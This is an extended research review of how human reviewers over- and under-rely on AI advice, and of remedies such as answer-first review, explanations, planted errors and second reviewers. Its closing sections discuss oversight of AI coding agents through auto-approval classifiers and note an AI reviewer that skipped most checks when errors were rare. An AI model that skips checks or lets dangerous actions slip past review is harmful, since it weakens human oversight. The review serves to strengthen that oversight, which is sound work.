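Researchers can use surveys to ask people about their attention, which logs can't capture. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, which included checking its output, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

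This fits the idea that trust reduces checking, but each person answered the survey only once, so it can't show that anyone's confidence had grown or that they checked less as a result. People may also be more confident in AI on easy tasks, which need less checking anyway. Both confidence and effort were self-reported, so people who like to think of themselves as careful may understate their confidence in AI and exaggerate their effort.

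People's reports of their own reliance are also unreliable. Most of the analysts who evaluated the farming programme repeated the agent's arguments without mentioning the agent. Even a truthful answer can mislead, since many of the engineering students who followed a wrong diagnosis could have said in a survey that they had checked it.

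## Remedies that change how each item is reviewed

People can stop checking without noticing it, so telling them to be careful may not help much. Researchers have tried changing the review process, such as by delaying the AI's advice or adding reasons to doubt it.

A good remedy helps people tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference, which is how Raees and Papangelis describe appropriate reliance. Reducing over-reliance isn't enough, because people could do that by ignoring the AI completely. Making people more suspicious can even be the wrong goal. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several remedies on AI-assisted writing and found that people judged faulty output more accurately than sound output. More suspicion would have led them to reject sound output even more often.

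### Answering first and waiting

Answer-first review and forced delays both give people a chance to form their own judgment before they see the AI's. These cognitive forcing techniques are meant to stop people from accepting a plausible answer without thinking it through. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested them with 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time.

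Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before the suggestion appeared. These three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
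| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people who used it still did much worse than people who had no AI. For the complete decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

Buçinca and colleagues don't report under-reliance, but their totals allow a rough estimate. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so when it was right, people must have picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if its advice appeared at once and about 67% of the time with forcing. The 5-point loss is imprecise and could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, forcing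 would lower accuracy by about 4.5 points.

People who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, so user ratings are a poor guide to choosing a design. Only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly on the complete decision when the AI was wrong.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing techniques failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations. Answering first also showed no sign of protecting the doctors who classified heart sounds while their AI got worse.

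*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested both orders with 70 doctors, who worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82%. This difference was not significant, and the true difference could be anything from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 8 points in favour of seeing the AI's answer first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

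The trial didn't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so it can't show what happened to over-reliance. The AI alone scored 87%, so doctors who deferred to it more would usually score higher. Answering first also took longer, 688 seconds per case versus 631, but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.

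Answer-first review has a further problem if the AI can see the reviewer's answer. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, highlights an exploratory analysis from the same trial. When the AI had seen a doctor's three diagnoses, its list included all three in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. This happened even though Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view. A doctor who answers first may therefore mistake a repetition of her own opinion for a second opinion. Bihorac suggests that the doctor and the AI should each record an impression before either sees the other's.

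### Advice on request or after a disagreement

If the AI's answer stays hidden until a reviewer asks for it, she has to look at the item first and can save the advice for cases where she is unsure. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Participants recruited online judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right about 92.5% of the pairs, but nobody told participants this figure or whether their own answers were right.

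In the first experiment, 80 people saw the advice automatically for half the pairs and could request it for the others. They requested it for only 27% of those pairs. When the AI was right, people were slightly but significantly less accurate if they had to request its advice. When it was wrong, they were slightly but not significantly more accurate, and overall accuracy didn't change.

People who requested advice followed it more often than people who saw it automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Giving advice only on request therefore seems to reduce over-reliance mostly because people see less of it.

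In a second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could request a score for how similar the faces were. They requested it for 12% of right verdicts and 20% of wrong ones, so they had some sense of when the AI was wrong. But after seeing the score, they followed both right and wrong verdicts less often, and overall accuracy again stayed the same.

In the third experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. They handled these disagreements well, switching 59% of the time when the AI was right and 16% when it was wrong. The published breakdown of their decisions gives these error rates:

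| | Advice always shown | Advice shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong when the AI was right | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Person wrong when the AI was wrong | 28% | 38% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. In this experiment, the error rates moved the other way. By their count, over-reliance fell from 2.1% of all decisions to 0.9%, but the 0.9% leaves out cases in which people had made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice. Kokje and colleagues acknowledge that including these cases raises the figure to 2.8%. In these cases, people saw no disagreement that would prompt them to look again. The figures for the AI's errors are rough because each person saw only three wrong verdicts in each condition.

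This design removes the second look that a reviewer most needs when she shares the AI's blind spots. It might still suit work where she and the AI rarely make the same mistakes, since people saw advice on only about 15% of the pairs.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help people check

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, even though it should help a reviewer spot bad reasoning. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people often take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of examining what it says. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues described earlier, explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, whether they were right or wrong.

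Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states, in a 2023 study that Bihorac also discusses. The clinicians judged the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. About half saw only the AI's predictions, while the others also saw which areas of the X-ray the model had used. In half of the AI-assisted cases, the researchers had made the predictions systematically biased. The table shows how accuracy changed from the clinicians' unaided level of 73%:

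| | Prediction alone | Prediction and image explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to biased advice, a gain that was not statistically significant. The true effect could be anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The explanations were a poor safeguard, though they didn't clearly make over-reliance worse. In University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A highlighted patch of lung shows which part of the image the model relied on, but not whether the model interpreted that part correctly.

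Other studies also found little benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, but adding explanations did not improve it significantly (88.5%). In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made more mistakes on questions about tutoring when they saw wrong AI suggestions, and highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect on over-reliance.

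Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) reply to such results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so an explanation helps only if it makes checking much easier. If the task is already easy, or the explanation is as hard to follow as the task is to do, people have no more reason to check than before.

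They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits, and an AI named the correct one 80% of the time. In the first study, half of the 340 participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, where finding the way unaided took the most effort. Accuracy in those mazes also rose, so people weren't simply rejecting more advice.

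Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not reduce over-reliance, because people had to trace them through the maze. In a small follow-up, turning the route blue after it crossed a wall eliminated over-reliance among 15 people. In another study, people over-relied less when the bonus for each correct maze was 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

Faster checks could also keep reviewers checking for longer as the AI's record of successes grows. In the earlier example, one-minute checks stopped being worthwhile after 47 successes in a row. If an explanation cut the check to 15 seconds without making it less reliable, checks would stop being worthwhile only after 191 successes in a row.

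The mazes were an unusually favourable test of explanations, because a wrong route had to cross a wall that anyone could see. But a false explanation of a diagnosis can be fluent and consistent with the evidence shown. In ordinary review, the closest equivalent to a visible wall may be a quotation that the reader can compare with the claim it is meant to support. Such quotations helped the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study without measurably increasing over-reliance.

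### Confidence displays, disclaimers and missing answers

Showing how confident an AI is should direct a reviewer's attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. This works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong and reviewers use that information. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displayed confidence helped people follow right advice and resist wrong advice, while text and visual explanations made no significant difference. Participants had already used the AI without these aids, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, a note about the AI's confidence did no better than an explanation alone, and Jain and colleagues' raters relied too much on the AI when its verdict came with a confidence score.

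Even an informative display can leave errors unchecked. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and the AI marks 20 answers as uncertain, including 6 of the wrong ones. A careful reviewer who checks only the marked answers can catch all 6, while someone who skims all 100 might catch 5 and has five times as many answers to read. But the first reviewer will miss the other 4 errors however careful she is, and she may never learn of them.

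*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three remedies on 400 online workers. Each person answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. Even the comparison group therefore used answer-first review. The first remedy added a disclaimer to verify the advice. The second highlighted the words that the model had generated with the least confidence. The third gave the argument without the answer, so people had to work out the answer themselves.

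The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer. The last row combines the two error rates to show how often people would make the wrong choice if the AI were right in 90% of disagreements:

| | No remedy | Disclaimer | Uncertain words highlighted | Answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed unhelpful advice (over-reliance) | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
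| Rejected helpful advice (under-reliance) | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| Wrong choices if the AI were right in 90% of disagreements | 36% | 31% | 47% | 42% |

Highlighting significantly reduced over-reliance, and so did leaving out the answer. Both also increased under-reliance, though not significantly. If those increases are real, both remedies would do more harm than good with an AI that is usually right.

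Only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance, which Bo and colleagues measured as the rate of following helpful advice divided by the rate of following unhelpful advice. The evidence for the disclaimer is weak, because the result was barely significant (p = 0.04), was one of 36 such comparisons made without correction for multiple testing, and did not recur with the bean jars. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that never changes.

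In the jar task, leaving out the answer mainly led more people to ignore the advice. The share who moved at all towards the advice fell from 91% to 67% when it was helpful and from 85% to 57% when it was unhelpful. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had taken on their first answer. None of the remedies significantly changed overall accuracy on either task.

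Participants' confidence did not help identify their mistakes. On the logic questions, it rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had been right to do so. A reviewer who double-checks only the decisions she feels unsure about could therefore miss many of her mistakes.

### Advice that adapts to the reviewer's trust

The remedies so far treat every reviewer alike, although some trust an AI too much and others too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried changing the advice as a person's trust changed. Participants worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. For each problem they answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, answered again and learned the right answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

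Doctors diagnosing computer-generated patients accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These differences don't prove that trust caused the mistakes. A doctor who is unsure of her own diagnoses may both trust the AI more and defer to it more. The group also had only 20 doctors, so a few people could account for much of the differences.

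The experiments that changed the advice are stronger evidence. Srinivasan and Thomason tested two additions separately, with doctors and with people answering science questions. When trust fell below 5, the AI added an argument for its answer, and when trust rose above 8, it added reasons its answer might be wrong. The supporting arguments reduced under-reliance at low trust by 13% to 31%, depending on the task, and the reasons for doubt reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10% to 23%. The sum of the two error rates also fell at these moments, so people were judging the advice better, not just accepting more or less of it.

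The same additions worked less well when they appeared on every problem. Always showing supporting arguments made the doctors' decisions less accurate. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse if they always saw reasons for doubt than if they saw none, perhaps because they had stopped reading the reasons closely.

A final test used a real language model, Llama 3.1, with 30 people in each group answering science questions:

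| | Ordinary advice | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance when trust was above 8 | 56% | 42% |
| Under-reliance when trust was below 5 | 65% | 44% |
| Accuracy when trust was below 5 or above 8 | 58% | 68% |

Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down, because the earlier tests paired the supporting arguments with a 15-second wait before the final answer. A 10-second pause without an argument also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a 10-second message that the AI was "thinking" didn't help.

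Using this remedy at work would require measuring how much each reviewer trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of each session, but their best estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 with people's own trust ratings, and none of their methods reliably detected high or low trust. Asking reviewers to rate their trust after every item would be tedious, and they would have less to base their ratings on if they never learned the right answers.

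The remedy may also work less well with a very accurate AI. The simulated AI was wrong often enough that reviewers' trust kept rising and falling. If an AI is right 98% of the time, most reviewers' trust will probably stay above 8, so they will see reasons for doubt on almost every item. The remedy would then no longer adapt to changes in trust, and showing reasons for doubt constantly was less effective.

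### Effects, costs and follow-up

The trials used tasks too different to rank the remedies by their results. They were also short, while a reviewer on the job might encounter the same pause or warning thousands of times and learn to click through it. And with most of these remedies, reviewers don't find out whether their checking works, as they would from outcome feedback or seeded errors.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Cost in time | Followed beyond one session? |
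|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first, waiting or clicking for advice | Buçinca and colleagues | Fell from 64% to 48% on one measure | Not reported, may have risen slightly | 30 seconds per item for the wait | No, 24 questions |
| Answering first with a language model | Everett and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | About 1 to 1.5 minutes per case | No, up to 6 cases |
| Advice on request | Kokje and colleagues | No significant change | Rose slightly | Not reported | No, 160 pairs of faces |
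| Advice only on disagreement | Kokje and colleagues | Rose from 28% to 38%, counting shared mistakes | Fell from 6.0% to 4.3% | Not reported | No, 120 pairs of faces |
| Image explanations | Jabbour and colleagues | No significant change | Not reported | Not reported | No, 6 cases with AI |
| Explanations that make checking easier | Vasconcelos and colleagues | Fell in the hardest mazes | Not reported, but accuracy rose | Not reported | No, 15 to 30 mazes |
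| Disclaimer | Bo and colleagues | 56% to 44% on logic questions, borderline | No significant change | Little | No, 4 questions |
| Highlighting uncertain words | Bo and colleagues | Fell from 56% to 38% on logic questions | 34% to 48%, not significant | Moderate | No, 4 questions |
| Leaving out the answer | Bo and colleagues | Fell from 56% to 37% on logic questions | Rose with the bean jars | Up to nearly double the time on advice | No, 4 questions |
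| Explanations adapted to trust | Srinivasan and Thomason | Fell from 56% to 42% at high trust | Fell from 65% to 44% at low trust | A trust rating after every item, plus reading time | No, 30 problems |

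## Remedies that change a reviewer's experience over time

A reviewer may see hundreds of good AI answers for every bad one, regardless of how she handles them. Her employer can change what she sees by planting errors in her queue, letting her see the AI fail during her training, or sending her fewer items.

### Why people miss rare targets

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues showed that people who search images miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a simulated baggage check, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

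*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much stronger evidence before reporting one, but they could still tell targets from other objects about as well. Signal detection theory predicts this shift in criterion. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The average shift is probably an overestimate, because smaller studies reported larger shifts.

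The shift may also be smaller for people who review AI output, since they seldom learn whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned the right answer after every image. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), 51 online workers judged whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. When the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%, workers called fewer ambiguous dots blue with feedback, but the same workers called more of them blue without it. A reviewer without feedback might likewise start objecting to trivial faults as serious ones become rare.

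An AI makes many kinds of error, and each kind is rarer than errors as a whole. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* draws on millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security. Players were very bad at finding items that almost never appeared.

### Bursts of frequent targets

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including slower responses and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped people find more rare targets. In that remedy, as Chen and Howe (2016) describe it in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, participants searched 1,000 images of bags without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. Ten bursts of 40 images interrupted this work, each with targets in half the images and feedback on whether participants had been right. With these bursts, they missed rare targets no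 more often than frequent ones.

The bursts added 400 images to the original 1,000. Participants also raised more false alarms. They had lowered their criterion for reporting a target without getting better at telling targets from harmless objects. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports a similar test with airport screeners, who found more weapons in a set of bags that contained many, and stayed better at finding them when weapons became rare again. According to Chen and Howe, the screeners did get better at telling weapons from other objects. But the effect of a burst fades over a few dozen images, so one burst at the start of a shift would do little by the afternoon.

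Planting single targets throughout the session might avoid this problem. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. They added 50 displays with feedback to 250 ordinary ones. Some students saw the extra displays in one burst, with a T in half of them, while others saw them scattered through the session, with a T in every one. Both methods improved detection by about the same amount.

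In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. When the researchers planted only Ts, students got no better at finding Os. In a third experiment, the researchers tracked the eyes of 32 students, who found 76% of targets with planting and 68% without it. With planting, the students looked sooner at shapes that resembled the more frequently planted target, but they did not look at more of each display. A fourth experiment suggested that planting works by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit.

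If AI review works the same way, employers need to plant the kinds of error they most want people to catch. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study caught most mistyped digits but missed most errors that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Planting more mistyped digits would probably not help them apply those rules.

### False threats at airport checkpoints

Many airports already plant targets, using software that inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When a screener reports the image, the software shows that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, say that many countries require this. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who catch too few false threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Studies have found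 that screeners catch about 80% to 90% of false threats, and the rate was 88% at the airport Riz à Porta and colleagues studied.

These field data don't show that the false threats help screeners find real ones. Real threats are too rare to count, and the catch rates have no comparison group of screeners who saw no false threats. Becker and colleagues infer a direct benefit from laboratory results such as their own, and say that airports have mainly used the system for training and monitoring.

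A high catch rate for false threats may also make a checkpoint seem safer than it is. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 95% for baggage screeners. That figure comes from undercover tests of US checkpoints that also measured how well staff searched people, so it isn't directly comparable with the 88%.

The records can show small changes during a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on aviation security, describes a study in which, when the workload was high, the catch rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster. Reliably detecting a fall from 88% to 86% takes about 4,400 false threats in each period. A large airport can collect that many, but a team of programmers probably can't.

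### Planting errors in AI output

Researchers have planted errors in AI output to measure how well people review it, as Anthropic did with its testers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects. Participants were often very confident when they missed a defect. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed it, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

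No published experiment seems to have tested whether regularly planting errors in AI output keeps reviewers' catch rates up. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting but does not test it. The evidence that it works comes from searches that take a few seconds, while a reviewer may need an hour to understand a program.

The ideal reviewer from signal detection theory provides a rough estimate of the benefits and drawbacks of planting errors. Suppose her d′ is 2, misses and false alarms are equally bad, and 20 of 1,000 items contain errors. She should catch three or four of them. If her employer plants another 89 errors, she should catch about nine of the original 20, because errors now make up 10% of her queue. But she should also wrongly stop about 18 good items instead of two, and she has 89 more items to review. Planting errors is therefore worthwhile only if missing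 a real error is much worse than raising a false alarm.

A reviewer who learns that she missed an error may also trust the AI less, if she believes the AI made it. If she knows that someone planted the error, she learns only about her own checking. An employer who keeps the planting secret will make the AI look worse than it is, and reviewers may then reject good work. Secrecy may not be necessary, since Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets and the participants still became more willing to report targets.

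Employers also have to make sure planted errors do no harm. The dangerous command that Anthropic's testers saw would never have run, but if a reviewer approves a bug planted in a real program, someone has to remove it.

### How many planted errors a measurement takes

To find out whether a reviewer's catch rate has changed, an employer compares two periods. This table shows how many planted errors each period needs for an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none:

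| Change in catch rate | Planted errors per period | Working days per period, at two a day |
|---|---|---|
| From 80% to 50% | 39 | 20 |
| From 17% to 5% | 106 | 53 |
| From 80% to 70% | 294 | 147 |

Even the drop from 80% to 50% takes about two months to confirm, one for each period. The drop in the second row, which uses the early and late catch rates from Anthropic's experiment, would take about five months to confirm. The employer could detect a decline within a single day only by pooling results by time of day over many weeks.

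Ten reviewers together could collect 106 results in six days instead of 53 days. But the pooled figure is an average, which could hide one reviewer who has stopped checking.

Acting on individual scores is risky for the same reason. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors, sees 20 planted errors a month and has to retrain if she catches fewer than 14 of them. She has a 9% chance of failing in any month and a 66% chance of failing at least once in a year, even if her accuracy stays the same. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining data over time and using a large, representative collection of threats.

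### When reviewers recognise the planted errors

Reviewers may learn to spot planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images from their own airport into which software had inserted a false threat. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, they found that 34% looked wrong in some way. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, as with a gun on top of a small purse. Of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, 65% looked wrong, compared with only 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

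Screeners at work have less time to notice such flaws than people rating images, so they probably recognise fewer than a third of the false threats. Still, recognising planted errors can badly distort a reviewer's measured catch rate. Suppose a reviewer catches 5% of an AI's real errors but recognises a third of the planted ones as planted. Her measured catch rate will be 37%, and her employer won't see that she is close to rubber-stamping.

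The AI's own past mistakes are probably harder to recognise than invented ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests replaying near misses after people with enough time and resources have worked out the right decision. The replayed cases must be new to the reviewer, and they will become less useful if an updated model makes different mistakes.

### Training that includes failures

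In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, students who had seen a diagnostic aid fail once were less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had tested failures as training with 24 people who used an aid in a similar simulation. Those who experienced failures in training later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail, though their checking was still incomplete.

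Teaching people about AI may not be enough. Bihorac describes a trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, in which 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each then worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the AI's suggestions. In one case, a woman had drooping eyelids and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited a test result the physicians had never received.

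Physicians given flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given sound advice on all six. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where everyone had sound advice, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by about 23 points. Flawed advice can therefore still lower scores substantially after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because all the physicians took it.

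### Regular work without the AI

A reviewer could also do some of her work without the AI. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in a flight simulation in which a computer monitored the engine gauges. Partway through, some participants took over the gauges for ten minutes. When the automation returned, these participants caught more of its failures than people who had used it throughout. Taking over may have broken a habit of ignoring the gauges, or given participants practice at reading them.

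Programmers could similarly review some changes without an AI's comments, but the simulation is weak evidence that this would help, because reading gauges is a simple skill and participants were also busy with other tasks.

Practice alone may not be the best way to build the skill that reviewing requires. Bihorac also describes a study of fourth-year medical students in China, who tried to diagnose one difficult case a week after the researchers took away all AI tools. The correct diagnosis came from 24.6% of those who had started with an AI that asked about their reasoning and gave no answers, 14.4% of those who could ask an AI for answers from the start, and 9% of those who had worked alone. The result comes from a single case and leaves out 107 of the 496 students. The students were also still learning the skill, and experts may need only practice to keep theirs.

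### Accountability for results

People may check more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students in a simulated flight task relied less on faulty automation when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An employer who judges reviewers mainly by how many items they clear gives them an incentive to check less carefully.

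Accountability may not overcome the effect of rare errors, though. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which filming people as they searched improved their detection overall, but they still missed more targets when targets were rare. Bonuses for accuracy helped in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze tasks but did not consistently help in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

Holding reviewers accountable is also hard when errors are rare and come to light months later, if at all. A careful reviewer may take the blame for one unlucky miss while a careless colleague's twenty misses go unnoticed. Planted errors would test both reviewers more fairly, if the employer collects enough results before judging them.

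### Second reviewers

Two reviewers who each catch half of all errors will together catch 75% if their mistakes are unrelated, but only half if they miss the same errors. The evidence on whether a second person helps is mixed. In Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 experiments, two people searching the same images missed about as many targets as the better searcher alone. Becker and colleagues cite a later study in which a second reader did reduce the tendency to miss more targets when they are rare.

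Chen and Howe asked whether planted targets would be a better use of the second reader's time. In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. The researchers imitated this system with volunteers looking for simple shapes, then compared it with a version that had one reader per image and many planted targets. The planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In both versions, further readers reviewed some of the decisions.

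With planted targets, people caught more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling images with a target from images without one. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. But each experiment had only 14 initial readers, so the experiments could have missed a moderate difference. Readers also took longer with planting in the first experiment, spending 22.8 seconds on images they judged clear, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading.

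Two programmers with the same training may miss the same errors when they review AI-written code. A second reviewer with different knowledge, such as a security specialist, should catch more of those errors than a colleague who repeats the same checks.

### Workload and time pressure

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how time pressure affects experts who use AI. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

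In about 7% of the estimates made with the AI, an expert whose earlier estimate was on the right side of a 25% threshold moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also was. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts also moved closer to the AI's estimates when they had less time.

The 7% probably overstates the harm from the AI, because nobody made a second set of estimates without it. An expert who said 26% might have said 24% two weeks later even without the AI. The AI also improved the experts' estimates overall and offset some of the harm from time pressure. Relying on it more can be sensible when an expert has only ten seconds to make her own estimate.

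Breaks should help if reviewers are tired, but little of the evidence comes from real work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 indexed studies of declining vigilance, and only four in real workplaces. One of the four found no decline among 16 radar operators.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends limiting how many items each person reviews in a given time, and pausing lower-priority agents or adding reviewers when the queue grows too long. If an employer sets the limit but does neither, reviewers face the same queue and can't keep to the limit.

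### Leaving routine items to an automated check

An automated check can reduce reviewers' workload by approving routine items and sending people only the doubtful ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that this can make oversight safer. It compares a system that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends 500. By the three-hundredth approval, the person reviewing 500 is tired and used to clicking "approve", so she may miss a malicious action that she would have noticed among five.

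Sending fewer items also makes errors less rare among them. Suppose 10 of 500 items are bad, and the check sends on the 50 most suspicious, including 7 of the bad ones. Errors then make up 14% of the reviewer's queue instead of 2%. But the remaining items may be harder to judge, because the check has removed the obviously good ones. The table shows how many errors an ideal reviewer would stop if misses and false alarms are equally bad:

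| What she reviews | Her d′ on those items | Her catch rate | Bad items stopped, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 items | 2.0 | 17% | 1.7 |
| The 50 most suspicious | 2.0 | 54% | 3.8 |
| The 50 most suspicious | 1.5 | 32% | 2.3 |
| The 50 most suspicious | 1.0 | 9% | 0.7 |

The check therefore helps unless the remaining items are much harder to judge. She would also have ten times as long for each item, which should raise her d′, but she loses that advantage if her employer fills the saved time with other work.

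Relying too much on the classifier, a common objection to such checks, would have done little direct harm in Anthropic's experiment, because the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers caught few of the rest.

The greater danger is that people give the agent riskier work because they trust the check. At the rates in that experiment, the agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through than under manual approval. If the manual reviewer were careful enough to catch 80% by herself, the threshold would be less than twice as many. Anthropic reports no test of whether people who no longer see prompts still follow its advice to review high-stakes changes themselves.

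Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A user may then have to judge suspicious commands after hours without practice. The prompts come right after a series of blocked actions, which at least gives her a reason to be alert.

Automatic approval also moves human review to the end of the task. At Adobe and Nuro, engineers review the finished code changes that agents produce in auto mode. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes, so their colleagues may have more to review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing only its output, and need to supervise it while it works. *Looks Fine to Me*, in which programmers confidently missed hidden defects, supports the first claim. Asking people to approve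 every command may not be a better way to supervise, since few testers refused a dangerous one.

An automated check can become less thorough too. When Lijo truthfully told an AI reviewer that 2% of the drafts contained an error, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of cases. It was weighing the benefits and drawbacks set out in its instructions, so its developers could have made it check more. But someone who relies on such a reviewer may not know how its developers weighed them.

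People can audit the automated check by reading a random sample of what it approves, but this is slow when errors are rare. If one approved item in 1,000 is bad, someone who reads 50 a week will see one about every 20 weeks, and may not notice it. Testing with planted errors is much faster, because a developer can run thousands of them through the check overnight, and it does not tire or learn to expect them.
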